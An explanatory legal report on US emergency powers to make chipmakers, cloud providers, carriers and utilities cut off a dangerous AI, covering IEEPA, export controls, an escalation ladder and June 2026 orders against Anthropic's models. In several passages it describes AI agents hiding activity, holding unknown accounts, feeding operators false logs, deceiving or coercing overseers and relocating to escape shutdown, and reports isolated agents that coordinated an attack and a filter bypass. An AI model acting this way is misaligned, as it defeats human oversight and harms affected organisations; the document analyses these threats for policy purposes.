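# Legal emergency powers to compel chipmakers, cloud providers and grid operators to cut off AI

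## What an order to cut off an AI would have to achieve

A cut-off order is a binding government order that a firm stop supplying an AI system with computing, chips, network access or electricity. It usually binds an infrastructure provider, such as a chipmaker, cloud or data-centre operator, network carrier or electric utility, rather than the company that built the AI. Governments have long held emergency and national-security powers over such firms, but they wrote almost none of those powers with AI in mind. In September 2026 President Trump said that existing law, including the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), already lets the federal government rein in a dangerous AI. Experts warned that nobody has tested these Cold War tools on the most capable models (Phillips, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, 2026).

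Stopping an AI that runs in a single building could be "trivially easy", says Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, in the newspaper explainer *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* (2026). But the strongest systems run across many computers at once, so switching off one server does not switch off the AI, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). What an order can achieve therefore depends on which part of the system its recipient controls.

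### What a running AI depends on

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, which is a very large computation on specialised chips. Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can do it.

A model by itself only produces output. An agent, meaning an AI that carries out tasks, also needs an ordinary computer program, called the harness, that gives the model its task, reads the reply and acts on it through email accounts, payment services and other tools. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, treats this distinction as legally important. A model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and the harness, which has access to the account, must send the message. Because the harness is conventional software,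 conventional measures such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model outputs.

The split also makes an agent harder to stop. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, writes in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a program that loses its link to one company's model can switch to another company's. He says a harness takes only 20 to 30 lines of code and could sit anywhere on the internet, so only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That conclusion is too strong when somebody has located the machines an agent runs on. The agents that businesses deploy are also usually larger. Perez describes several programs working together, each with its own accounts and permissions. But Nguyen is right that an order that reaches only the model may not stop the agent.

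Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent. "Deployer" in the table means the firm that puts the model to use.

| Site | Who typically controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program, which may retry, substitute another tool or take another route |
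| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The model, still available to its other users; the program can start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The program, with its requests to other services already sent |
| The chips | Chipmaker or regulator | Chips already delivered, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything the agent has already done outside the building |

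Halting an AI at any site does not undo a sent message, a completed payment or an altered record. Cutting the power may also destroy the logs that investigators need to reconstruct what happened. Perez does not claim that the list is complete. A shared store of software components was a seventh place where someone could have intervened in July 2026. Some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company meant to keep apart during a test, passed messages through the store, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

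General emergency powers matter most for the lower half of the table, because Perez found no AI-specific statute in force that covers the servers a deployment runs on, the chips or the electricity.

Many proposals begin with chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats computing hardware as the main point of intervention and grades the technical readiness of each way to control it. Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors scores high, as does restricting use at the data centre. Controls built into the chip score low, which means that not even a working prototype exists. These grades are preliminary estimates from July 2025. If they still hold, a chipmaker can refuse new deliveries but has no ready way to switch off processors it has already sold. The operator of the data centre that houses them can do so in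 minutes.

### The escalation ladder

The Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026) covers much the same ground. It lists six steps in the order people would try them and gives a reason why each might fail.

1. The developer or deployer detects the problem, unless the system hides its activity or nobody is watching closely.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects it and revokes its credentials. The agent may hold accounts that no human knows about.
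3. The developer shuts down the model, which does nothing about copies on machines that the developer does not control.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the facility, if the operator is willing, reachable and not itself compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal, in time.
5. Carriers, internet exchanges and colocation operators, which rent out space, power and connection for a tenant's own hardware, cut the network under compulsion. One missed path is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both.
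6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the site running, or the agent may use computers outside US jurisdiction.

Each scheme covers a party that the other omits. The six sites leave out network carriers and the ladder leaves out chipmakers, although a government looking for leverage would consider both. Compulsion comes late on the ladder, whose first three rungs depend on the developer, the deployer or the cloud provider acting voluntarily.

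Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the upper rungs might all fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people in charge may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause any of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it, so the four could well occur together. They also acknowledge that cutting off an agent is unlikely to work if it can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their argument concerns a middle range of danger, in which a moderately capable system runs on hardware that someone can identify. Cut-off orders in general make the most sense in that range.

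Some evidence suggests that whether the main obstacle to stopping an AI is legal or technical depends on the kind of case. Perez had language models from two rival laboratories independently code about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and retained 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 per cent of those, no stop took place. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring mostly lacked legal authority, while cases involving agentic systems mostly lacked technical capacity. Because language models did the coding, these results are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a broader statute would not be enough by itself.

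### Four kinds of order

Emergency statutes let a government forbid a supplier from making a transaction, require it to supply something, make it disconnect a customer, or take control of its facilities. A power to do one of these things may be nearly useless for doing another.

An order that forbids a dealing bars a firm from selling to, serving or trading with a certain party, or from exporting a certain item without a licence. Export controls and sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) work this way. The effect depends on what the firm supplies. A cloud provider supplies computing continuously, so a ban on providing it amounts to a shutdown, but a ban on selling chips does not stop the chips that customers have already installed.

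The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private production for national defence, which ordinarily means making a firm supply something rather than withhold it. To use this power to cut off an AI, the government would have to argue that a shutdown is itself a service it can demand, or claim the machines the AI runs on for its own work, displacing the AI.

Disconnection, in which a carrier stops carrying traffic or a utility stops delivering power, is the closest option to unplugging the AI. It does not require the AI owner's cooperation, but in a shared building it can also cut off every other tenant.

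A government that takes control of a facility puts its own people, or people it appoints, in charge. That deals with an operator who refuses, but the people put in charge would still need the engineers to tell them which machines to stop and in what order. Perez observes that public regulators cannot act at the sites themselves.

### Declared emergencies, and powers that need none

In US law a national emergency is a formal status that only the president can declare, under the National Emergencies Act. Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor on December 2, 2026, but his speech changed no law (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Even a president's declaration does not by itself order any firm to do anything. It lets the president use powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, of which IEEPA is the most used.

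The president can use IEEPA powers only against the threat declared in the emergency. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which the president issued on August 26, 2026, invokes IEEPA. It concerns foreign-made equipment that could expose the power system to sabotage, according to Raw Story's *Trump declares national emergency over 'extraordinary' threat in America's power grid* (2026). That emergency would therefore be a poor basis for turning off a data centre over the AI it runs.

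Several of the quicker powers do not require a national emergency, because Congress gave each statute its own trigger, meaning the facts or formal finding an official must have before acting. Export controls rest on their own legislation, and the Commerce Department used an export-control directive in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department itself finds that an electricity emergency exists. Section 215A of the same Act requires the president to declare a "grid security emergency", which is legally separate from a national emergency.

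Two older safety laws, both dealing with urgent physical harm, show how much the speed of an emergency order depends on who can issue it. Perez notes that under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own stop order, lasting up to sixty days, when going to court is impracticable. But a workplace-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal district court for an order.

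### Five questions

Perez asks of any stop what someone can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Five questions are enough to cover orders to infrastructure providers.

In the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If the legal trigger for an emergency power had required officials to name the responsible party, or to show that it was foreign, they could not have used the power during those four days.

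The order has to bind a firm that controls a site where the AI is running. A statute that covers electric utilities, for example, may not cover the company that owns the site's backup generators.

An emergency power may allow officials to forbid an action, require one, disconnect a system or take it over. A court might not let them use a power to do one of these things as authority to do another.

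How quickly an order works depends on both the time needed to issue it and the time it then takes to have an effect. An agency can sign a chip embargo in an afternoon, but the embargo may not limit the AI for months.

The rules for review must establish whether a firm may contest an order before complying, and whether the order stays in force during the challenge. A mistaken order could cut off a service that hospitals and utilities depend on, but blocking a justified one could leave a dangerous AI running.

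### Three test cases

Case A is a US developer that serves its own model from its own US data centre and refuses to stop. The machines' location and owner are known. The first four rungs of the ladder fail together because one firm controls the model, its servers and the building, and that firm is unwilling to act. The chipmaker has already delivered the chips. The government could still issue an order to the carriers, the utility or the developer itself, though on-site power would be an obstacle to cutting off electricity through the utility. This is physically the easiest of the three cases, but it is difficult to find a statute that lets the government compel a domestic company with no foreign connection.

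In Case B, an agent runs on rented US capacity under a customer's account, and no foreign party is known to be involved. Colgan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity at a colocation centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees, while feeding the firm false logs. The developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware. If the customer rents from a cloud provider, that provider can close the account. A colocation operator supplies only space, power and connection, so it can only cut off the tenant's equipment or leave it alone. Nobody in this case is openly defiant. The main difficulty is getting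 evidence, and the agent may have rented capacity elsewhere by the time there is enough.

In Case C, a copy of the weights runs in a foreign data centre on American-designed chips. The US government can give orders to the chip designer, but the designer has little control over hardware it has already sold. The foreign operator, carrier and utility answer to another government. Barnett and colleagues warn that once powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very hard. The hardware is also difficult to find. Serving a model takes far less computing than training it, as Colgan and colleagues point out, so the sites that could run a copy are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained the model.

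## Sanctions powers: the International Emergency Economic Powers Act

IEEPA is the law behind most US sanctions. Once the president has declared a national emergency, the Act lets him freeze property and ban dealings with particular people, companies or countries. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) does most of the daily work, adding names to a public list of people and firms with whom Americans may not do business. This suits a government that needs to act quickly, because OFAC needs no court order beforehand and a listing binds every US cloud provider, chipmaker and bank at once. But Congress wrote the Act for foreign threats, which limits its use against an AI that Americans built and run.

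### A foreign threat and a foreign interest

Under the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, an order must pass two tests of foreign connection. The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The Act's main power also covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest".

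A model that a foreign company trains and runs abroad, and that attacks American hospitals, easily meets the Act's threat test. So does an American model stolen by a foreign intelligence service, because the threat now comes from that service. The test is harder to apply when an American customer runs an American agent that has rented a few servers overseas. The Act does not define how much of a threat's source must be abroad to count as a "substantial part", and courts have rarely questioned a president's finding that an emergency exists.

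A new threat requires a new declaration of national emergency, but the president can make one quickly. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately after acting, but does not need its approval first.

OFAC defines "property" very broadly, to include contracts and services of any kind, leases, copyrights, and liens, which are a lender's claims on a borrower's assets. A foreign customer's account with a US cloud provider is therefore property, and a foreign bank with a lien on an American data centre's servers has an interest in those servers. The case that a foreign shareholder has such an interest is weaker, because shareholders ordinarily own shares in a company and not its machines. A foreign chip manufacturer that has delivered its goods and been paid normally has no remaining interest in them.

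### What the president may order

For property that passes the test, the Act lets the president investigate, regulate, prevent or prohibit almost any use or transaction. He may also "nullify" or "void" it, "direct and compel" it, or block it while an investigation is under way. Most sanctions forbid something, but the power to "direct and compel" could also support an order that a cloud provider close a foreign customer's account. The power to block during an investigation allows the Treasury to freeze property first and complete its case later, which would help when an AI is moving faster than the investigators.

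Taking over a facility is much harder. The Act has a separate power to confiscate property, but the president can use it only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. Even then, it covers only the property of foreigners who the president finds took part in or aided the hostilities or attack.

Infrastructure providers have good reasons to obey quickly. The Act protects anyone who complies in good faith from liability, so a customer could not successfully sue its cloud provider for breach of contract over a government-ordered cut-off. A firm that disobeys faces a civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

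### What the tariff ruling left

In 2025 President Trump used the Act to put tariffs on imports from almost every US trading partner, relying on the power to "regulate" importation. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that the word does not cover tariffs. They reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that Congress grants taxing powers separately and expressly. None of the other eight verbs in the list gives a power to raise revenue. The majority rejected the government's argument that a president who may ban imports must also be able to take the milder step of taxing them, because tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the powers Congress listed.

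This reasoning clearly allows a ban on serving a foreign AI operator, because "prohibit" is one of the powers the Act lists and the majority gave bans on transactions as an example of how presidents properly use the Act. The majority declined to set the limits of "regulate", which probably still supports ordinary conditions on trade, such as requiring cloud providers to check who their foreign customers are.

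Improvised measures are riskier since the tariff case. For example, the government might defend installing its own managers in a data centre as a milder step than closing it, but the Court rejected an argument of the same form in that case. The government could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which upheld the suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran even though the Act's text did not authorise it. However, the 2026 majority described that decision as "exceedingly narrow".

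Three of the six justices, led by Chief Justice Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of extraordinary economic and political significance. They refused to make an exception for emergency laws. This part of the opinion is not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text, while the three dissenters thought the Act authorised tariffs clearly enough. An order closing a leading American AI company would still raise two of the concerns Roberts had about the tariffs, because no president has used the Act that way and the economic effects would be very large.

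### The exemptions for communication and information

The Act gives the president no authority to regulate, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or imports and exports of information or informational materials in any format. It also exempts humanitarian donations and travel. Because a chatbot's main product is text, the exemptions for communication and information matter more for AI than for an oil company or a bank.

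Whether a model's weights count as informational material is unsettled. The statute's examples include publications, films, compact disks and news feeds, and a weights file published for anyone to download somewhat resembles these. But the exemption does not cover exports controlled under certain export-control provisions, so weights that need a licence on national-security grounds might not be exempt.

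Courts applied the exemptions to internet services in 2020. That August President Trump used the Act against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat, and the Commerce Department then listed what US firms would have to stop doing. The prohibitions covered app-store downloads, hosting, content delivery and carrying internet traffic, so they closely resembled an order to cut off an AI system. Judges blocked the bans before they took effect.

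In *TikTok v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington found that the government was probably indirectly regulating both informational materials and personal communications. In *Marland v. Trump*, a case brought by three TikTok creators, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia relied on the exemption for informational materials. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban on free-speech grounds instead, finding that many Chinese-speaking users had no real substitute for the app. President Biden withdrew the TikTok and WeChat orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled.

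These were preliminary decisions by trial courts about apps that carry human speech. A foreign chatbot with millions of American users would have a fair claim to the same protection, since an order to stop hosting it would also cut off the text it produces. An agent that steals passwords would have a much weaker claim, because the government would be restricting the supply of computing to something that breaks into networks, and any text it produced would be incidental.

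Congress avoided the exemptions by passing a separate law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024. It bars firms from distributing or hosting TikTok, or certain other apps that a foreign adversary controls, unless the owner sells the app. The Act binds app stores and hosting firms directly, expressly includes cloud hosting, and allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each US user. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it as applied to TikTok in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025.

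The 2024 law would be a poor emergency tool against a foreign AI. Before applying it to another company's app, the president must give public notice and report to Congress at least 30 days ahead, and the ban doesn't start until 270 days after the decision. The law also covers only services with more than a million monthly users where people can see content from other users, so a chatbot that holds private conversations may not be covered.

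The government hardly enforced the law, even against TikTok. The law covered the firms that could cut off the app, and the Supreme Court had upheld it, but President Trump preferred a deal. The ban took effect on January 19, 2025, and the app was offline for less than a day. On January 20 Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he then extended the pause several times. The Justice Department assured app stores and hosting firms in writing that they would face no liability. A new joint venture took over TikTok's US business in January 2026. Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, describes the forced sale as largely unprecedented in American policy.

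### Software that nobody owns

Sanctions raise a different problem when nobody controls the software. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. It pools users' cryptocurrency deposits so outsiders cannot easily tell whose money is whose. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change or remove the main programs. North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen funds. OFAC sanctioned it in 2022, and six users sued.

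In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled for the users. Judge Don Willett wrote that the Act lets the president block property, and that property is something a person can own. Ownership requires at least some control, usually including the right to keep others out. Nobody could alter the Tornado Cash programs, delete them or stop anyone from using them, so they were not property under the Act.

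The Treasury argued that the programs were contracts or services, both of which appear in OFAC's definition of property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and one side here was only code. He also said that a service involves human effort, while the programs were a tool used to provide a service. The trial judge had compared the programs to a vending machine, which offers a bargain to anyone who puts in a coin, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or unplug it.

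By that test, most AI systems can be sanctioned. Their weights are stored on disks, and whoever controls a disk can delete the weights on it. The servers have an owner, and the rental agreement has two parties. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* makes the same distinction for blockchain software, since the court's reasoning would not seem to apply where an organisation can still change its program or block people from using it.

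A model that anyone can download is harder to block. No one can recall it, so the Treasury might fail if it tried to block "the model" itself. It could still act against particular copies, and against machines in which a foreign person has an interest. An agent that pays for its own servers in cryptocurrency and that no one controls would be the hardest to block. Its hosting service is property, but the Treasury can block that service only if someone foreign has an interest in it, and it is doubtful that a computer program can be a foreign national. Willett left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" at all and whether it had an "interest" in the programs.

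He acknowledged the drawback of having some uncontrollable technology beyond the reach of sanctions, but left it to Congress to update the law. The sanctions had not been very effective anyway. The programs kept running, and anyone with an internet connection could use them. A blacklist depends on people and firms obeying it, so it will do little to stop software that runs on thousands of computers whose owners ignore it.

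The Treasury tried to limit its defeat. On March 18, 2025, it asked the trial court to confine the judgment to the unchangeable programs, or to pause the case so that it could lift the sanctions itself, according to the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund. Three days later it removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the court. The law firm Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* notes that the department presented the removal as its own choice, without conceding that the ruling required it. The users suspected that the department wanted to be able to impose the sanctions again.

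The judge still ruled for them on April 28, holding the sanctions unlawful and barring the government from enforcing them (MLex, *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules*, 2025). According to Keely's *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2025), the bar is permanent.

Prosecutors also pursued the software's developers. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but deadlocked on the charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. The government asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

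### Orders that already reach computing

Presidents have used the Act to create several standing programmes that affect computing. Under these programmes, officials do not need to declare a new emergency if the AI fits the threat described in an existing declaration.

The oldest is President Obama's cyber-sanctions order of April 2015, Executive Order 13694. It lets the Treasury block the property of people responsible for serious cyberattacks, and of those who give them material or technological support. President Trump narrowed the order to foreign persons in June 2025. The Treasury could therefore sanction a foreign company whose AI attacks American networks, or a foreign host that knowingly keeps it running, but it could not use this order against an American developer. The order depends on an emergency that the president must renew every year.

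Executive Order 13873, which Trump issued in May 2019, allows the Commerce Department to ban transactions in technology products from suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. In June 2024 Commerce issued its first outright ban on a company's products under the order, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Kaspersky had to stop new US sales on July 20 and software updates on September 29 that year, and the ban has no end date.

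Stopping updates gradually disables an antivirus program, because it no longer recognises new threats. A trained model can keep working without updates, so a similar ban on an AI would also have to cover hosting. The procedure is also slow for an emergency, because Commerce ordinarily sends the supplier a preliminary decision and considers its reply before making a final one.

The programme closest to a cut-off power for cloud computing is unfinished. Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, directed Commerce to require US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It also allowed Commerce to prohibit or restrict accounts belonging to particular foreign persons, or in particular countries, to prevent cyberattacks. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a customer-identification rule that would also require providers to report foreign customers who train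 large AI models, but it left office without making the rule final. The proposal's status in late 2026 is unclear. Under the order, Commerce cannot require account restrictions until 180 days after a final rule, even in an emergency.

### Cases C, B and A

The Act is best suited to Case C, in which a copy of the weights runs in a foreign data centre, because the operator and the source of the threat are both foreign. If the copy has carried out cyberattacks, the Treasury could list the operator under the 2015 order. Otherwise the president could declare a new emergency and sign an order the same day. American firms would have to stop selling the operator chips, maintaining its equipment and processing its payments. But the AI could keep running on the chips already installed until something broke or the operator ran out of money. The Treasury can also threaten foreign suppliers with sanctions,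 although their own governments may forbid them to comply.

In Case B, where the agent runs on rented American capacity, the Act's usefulness depends on who is behind the customer's account. If that person is foreign, the Act works well, because the rental contract is property with a foreign interest, the provider is within US jurisdiction, and the Treasury can block the account while it investigates. The president can also demand sworn information and business records about possible foreign interests, which may be the most useful power at the start. If the customer proves to be American, the order loses its legal basis.

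Guessing that an attacker is foreign is therefore risky. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an order based on that guess would have become very hard to defend once OpenAI found that the agents were its own, although the order might already have stopped the attack by then.

The Act is a poor fit for Case A, the US developer that refuses to stop. The developer's data centre, staff and model are all American, and the danger comes from its refusal. To use the Act, officials would have to find a foreign threat and a foreign interest in property that have little to do with why they want the machines off.

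### Could the Act reach a home-grown AI?

The argument that the Act could not be used against a purely domestic AI developer starts with the statute's purpose. Congress passed the Act to deal with threats from abroad and required a foreign connection for both the threat and the property. The U.S. Supreme Court majority described the listed powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company that runs its own model in its own building for American customers fits neither description. The majority also summarised the threat test as requiring a danger "originating primarily" abroad, which is stricter than the statute's "substantial part". The "originating primarily" wording comes from the opinion's background section and was not part of the holding, but a developer's lawyers would certainly quote it.

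The government's conduct gives some support to this view. It used export controls when it restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) mentions IEEPA only as another authority that may be relevant.

The best reply is that few large AI developers are purely domestic, and that "any interest" is a low bar. Courts have let the Treasury use the Act against American organisations before. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to lift a freeze on an Illinois charity's assets because a foreign beneficial interest in them was enough. A foreign lender's lien on a developer's servers would be a more conventional property interest. For the foreign threat the Act requires, the president could declare an emergency over foreign spies stealing the model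 or foreign criminals using it. Shutting the model down would deal with that threat, even if it also served other purposes.

This framing would also help the government in court. Evans proposes that judges defer more when a restriction keeps strategic advantages from an adversary, and less when it protects American industry. Keeping a domestic model out of foreign hands fits the first category, but shutting it down because it is dangerous in itself fits neither.

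The reply works where the foreign connection is real, as when investigators have evidence that a foreign government is about to steal the weights and a foreign bank has a claim on the servers. It could also support a narrower order, such as a ban on serving foreign customers. In Case A, with no foreign party involved, the argument against is stronger. The lender's lien would bring the servers within the Act, but it would not make the developer's refusal a foreign threat. A president might still sign such an order. The utility or network carrier that received it would face criminal penalties for wilfully ignoring a valid order and would have legal protection for complying in good faith. Many firms would probably comply first and leave the developer to challenge the order in court.

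## Export-control orders to AI developers and chipmakers

The US government can use export-control law without declaring an emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is a permanent statute that lets the Commerce Department require licences for supplying certain American goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners. In June 2026 the department used it against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the company took its two most capable models offline the same evening. That was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to the National Law Review. Commerce has used the same kind of order on chipmakers for years. These orders stop chipmakers' sales just as quickly, but have almost no effect on the chips their customers already own.

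### What counts as an export

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These apply to everything in the United States and to every US-origin item anywhere in the world, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Most of these items need no licence, but BIS requires one if its control list restricts the item for the country concerned, or if the buyer or intended use is under a special restriction.

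Exports include shipments and transmissions out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. Releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*. Lawyers call this a "deemed export" because the law treats the information as sent to that person's home country. An engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a colleague on a work visa may therefore need a licence. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

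Each of these definitions involves a border or a foreigner. When an American chipmaker sells processors to an American data centre for use there, nothing is exported, so BIS cannot stop the sale under ECRA.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually imposes an export control by publishing a rule. It can also impose one on a single firm by sending an "is informed" letter, which states that a named export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect when the letter arrives. Several sections of the regulations provide for such letters. Under the section on military intelligence, 15 CFR 744.22(b), BIS may notify a firm that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in China, Russia or another listed country.

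The firm gets no hearing beforehand, and the public cannot comment. Congress exempted ECRA decisions from the usual statutes on agency procedure and court review, although a firm can still argue that the agency broke the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026).

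A firm that gets a letter can apply for a licence, but it must stop exporting in the meantime. Wilful violations carry the same maximum fine and prison term as under IEEPA. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting anything covered by the regulations, which would ruin most chip companies.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's filters. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios'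 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, presents the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the written order. On the Axios timeline, the government set the deadline by phone about four hours before any order existed, so the deadline had no legal force of its own.

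The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, and Bloomberg later obtained a copy. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but he did not say why the restriction was necessary.

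As legal grounds, he cited the military-intelligence rule described above and a provision of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), that lets Commerce place interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Lawyers at Mayer Brown examined both grounds in detail on Mondaq.

The letter's operative sentence did not require Anthropic to stop serving Americans. But the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for all customers. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. The models also disappeared from the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services that resold them. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

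The shutdown was total because the company's records did not show its users' citizenship. A developer that had checked passports when customers signed up could have obeyed the same letter and kept its American business running. Even then, the many firms that build a model into their internal tools and automated workflows would have had a compliance problem. The National Law Review warned that they might need to keep foreign employees and contractors from reaching the model indirectly.

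### The partial release and the return

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. Under it, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

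He withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, and access returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models that are significantly more capable in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. DW reported that a letter seen by Reuters linked the end of the restrictions to commitments of this kind.

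Perez points out that laws on stopping AI almost never provide for such a staged return, in which officials restore access step by step as evidence comes in. In this case the stages were improvised. Nobody had published the conditions for lifting the order, and the officials who had imposed it also decided when Anthropic had met them.

### Is using a model an export?

When a person in Canada asks Fable a question, they send text to Anthropic's service and receive text back, while the model's weights stay where they are. Reddie describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology. The legality of the June order depends largely on whether export law covers that kind of access.

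The regulations make it difficult to argue that access to a model counts as an export. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or when someone passes on such information in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the fullest legal analysis of the order, concludes that an ordinary user sees none of this information, whether weights, source code or a description of the model's design. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mondaq notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

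Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would have little purpose if BIS already had that power. The bill was still pending when Commerce sent the June letters.

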